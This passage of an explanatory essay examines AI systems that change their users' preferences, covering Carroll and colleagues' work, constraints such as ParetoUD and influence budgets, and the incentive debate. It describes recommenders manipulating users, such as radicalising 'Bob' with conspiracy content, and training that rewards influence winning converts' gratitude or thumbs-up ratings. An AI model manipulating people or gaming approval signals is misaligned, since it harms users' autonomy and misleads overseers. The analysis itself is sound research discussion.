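Whether a person can later reverse a change is a poor test of whether the changed judgement is their own. Bob's change is completely reversible, and he stays a conspiracy theorist only because he no longer wants to leave. An option to quit protects people only while they might still want to use it. Some good changes, such as learning to read, are also hard to undo, and people sometimes deliberately give up the power to change their minds, as the person with the social media app did.

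Covertness is one of four elements that the 2023 paper finds in definitions of manipulation, along with incentive, intent and harm. Manipulation doesn't require an incentive, because a system behaving randomly could manipulate someone by chance. Requiring intent would exclude behaviour that a system found by chance while exploring, but researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system. Nor do incentive and intent distinguish manipulation from good teaching, since a good tutor has both an incentive and an intention to change the pupil.

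Harm comes closest to what separates Bob from Diana. Using it as a test requires choosing a baseline and deciding which outcomes are worse, and people disagree about both. When a country registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, many more people end up registered, partly because opting out takes effort. The policy saves lives, but some critics count bypassing people's deliberation as a harm.

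*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral judgements shift over time. A developer who collects ratings over months must decide how to treat such shifts. Training should give more weight to recent answers if the shift reflects better-formed preferences, but should treat the variation as noise if people are merely answering inconsistently. The ratings alone may not show which explanation is correct.

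### Forbidding change or choosing one self

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper also examines objectives that a developer could adopt without first settling what makes a change legitimate. The most cautious is the strict rule mentioned earlier, which forbids any departure from the person's natural evolution. With ξ again for the sequence of cognitive states, the system maximises current ratings,

E_π[Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ_t)], subject to P(ξ | π) = P(ξ | π_noop).

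This protects Bob. It also keeps Diana on the couch and would stop a tutor from teaching anything that changed what the pupil valued.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a looser constraint, which permits some influence but limits its size and speed. A developer measures how far the person's expected preferences have moved from where a baseline policy would have left them. The total shift over the period must stay below a budget, B, and no single step may shift the preferences by more than δ_max. If the developer can't observe preferences directly, they can compare what people would choose in a fixed situation.

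A limit on speed gives people time to notice a change and object, which makes some of the earlier tests more useful. But Bob and Diana would use up the same amount of the budget, so a small budget would rule out a good education and a large one would leave room for slow radicalisation.

Alternatively, a developer could choose one privileged state, θ*, and score everything by it. For Bob, θ* would be his natural state, and for Diana it might be her energised state. Some philosophers would instead choose the person's fully informed, impartial and calm self, whose ratings the developer would have to guess. Choosing θ* also doesn't guarantee that the person will stay in it, as Derek's case showed.

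Critics of paternalism argue that people have no "true preferences", or that outsiders can't know them reliably. *What I Really, Really Want*, an article on the ethics of nudging, replies that these objections also undermine ordinary ideas of autonomy and authenticity. The reply is fair, since most people understand the distinction someone draws by saying of a gambling binge, "that wasn't really me". But people can draw that distinction for themselves more easily than a company can draw it for millions of users.

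### Giving every self a veto

The last proposal, *ParetoUD*, avoids choosing between selves. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability". A policy has this property if every state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

E_π[Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ)] ≥ E_π_noop[Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ)] for every θ.

Inaction always qualifies, so a second condition favours doing something useful where possible. The policy must be *Pareto efficient* among those that qualify, meaning no other qualifying policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others.

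For Bob, let n be the number of times a policy is expected to show him conspiracy content, and let doing nothing be worth 0 as before. Influenced Bob scores the policy at 100n and natural Bob at −100n. Natural Bob accepts it only if −100n ≥ 0, so n must be 0. The system therefore must not show him conspiracy content, however long the horizon is and however much influenced Bob would enjoy it. By the same calculation, the system must not nudge Diana at all.

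The rule permits more when the selves disagree less. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can encourage either career. Taylor the cook would prefer cooking and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying undecided is worst. The ratings below and the option of a careers leaflet are invented.

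| Who is rating | Do nothing | Encourage cooking | Encourage teaching | Offer a leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Taylor the cook | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Taylor the teacher | 0 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

All three interventions are unambiguously desirable. The leaflet is not efficient, because every Taylor would prefer encouragement towards either career. Neither career is rated higher than the other by every Taylor, so ParetoUD permits encouraging either. It therefore lets the system change what Taylor wants, even though the situation is normatively ambiguous. Applying it never requires comparing one Taylor's points with another's.

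Under ParetoUD, every self the system *could* produce has a veto, even if the system never produces it. Suppose the system could also turn Taylor into a recluse who rated every intervention at −1. The recluse would veto all three, leaving only inaction. The more ways a system can change people, the more selves it has to satisfy, so ParetoUD may allow the most persuasive assistants the fewest actions.

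ParetoUD can be too permissive, although it is usually criticised as too cautious and Carroll and colleagues themselves call it conservative. Pettigrew's unhappy parent rates parenthood above a child-free life both before adopting (128 to 120) and afterwards (12 to 8). If those are the only two selves, ParetoUD permits a nudge towards adoption and even rules out doing nothing. The parent's rating of the life they actually have falls from 120 to 12, but this doesn't affect the result because the rule never compares the two selves. That prevents an enthusiast from outvoting natural Bob, but it also means the rule ignores a change that leaves someone much less happy with their life.

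### Removing the incentive or using it

Some researchers avoid distinguishing good influence from bad by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues describe this conservative approach in their 2023 paper and associate it with Krueger's group and with Evans and Kasirzadeh.

The tests' weaknesses are a good argument for this caution. If a developer rewarded a system for influence that passed one of them, training would favour whatever passed, including the gratitude of people the system had converted. The company applying the test would often profit from a lenient result. A mistake would also spread further than a bad teacher's, since one assistant can push millions of people in the same direction. Removing the incentive doesn't stop people from learning, because a user can still change their mind after reading a good answer even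 if the system gains nothing from it.

The opposing argument is that some products are meant to influence their users. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. It has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless if it ignored that incentive. People can also ask to be influenced, for instance by telling a recommender that they would like to become more interested in mathematics. Refusing such a request would not be neutral towards them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar argument about whole societies, saying that a system that holds its users closely to their past preferences will increasingly fail to match their values as those values change.

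The two sides are closer than they seem on the maths tutor. A developer can reward the tutor for the pupil's results in an exam that someone else sets and marks, and not for the pupil's ratings of it. The tutor then has an incentive to teach, but no incentive to be liked unless that helps the pupil learn. The dispute is harder to settle for a therapy chatbot, because no outside exam can determine whether a patient is right to want a different life.

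In such cases a developer could at least ask people what kind of influence they want. The 2023 paper suggests that Facebook might ask users how much time they want to spend on the site next month, and have its recommender take account of the answer. Following Pettigrew, a company could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Both answers can mislead in the ways already described, and a company that earns money from attention may not want to act on the first. But someone who asked for a change, understood how it would happen and still approves of it later has a much stronger claim than Bob does that their new judgement is their own.

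Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a settled theory of changing selves. But therapists also answer to teachers, colleagues and professional rules, so a patient's gratitude is only one of the checks on their work. A chatbot trained mainly on its users' thumbs-up ratings would have far fewer checks.
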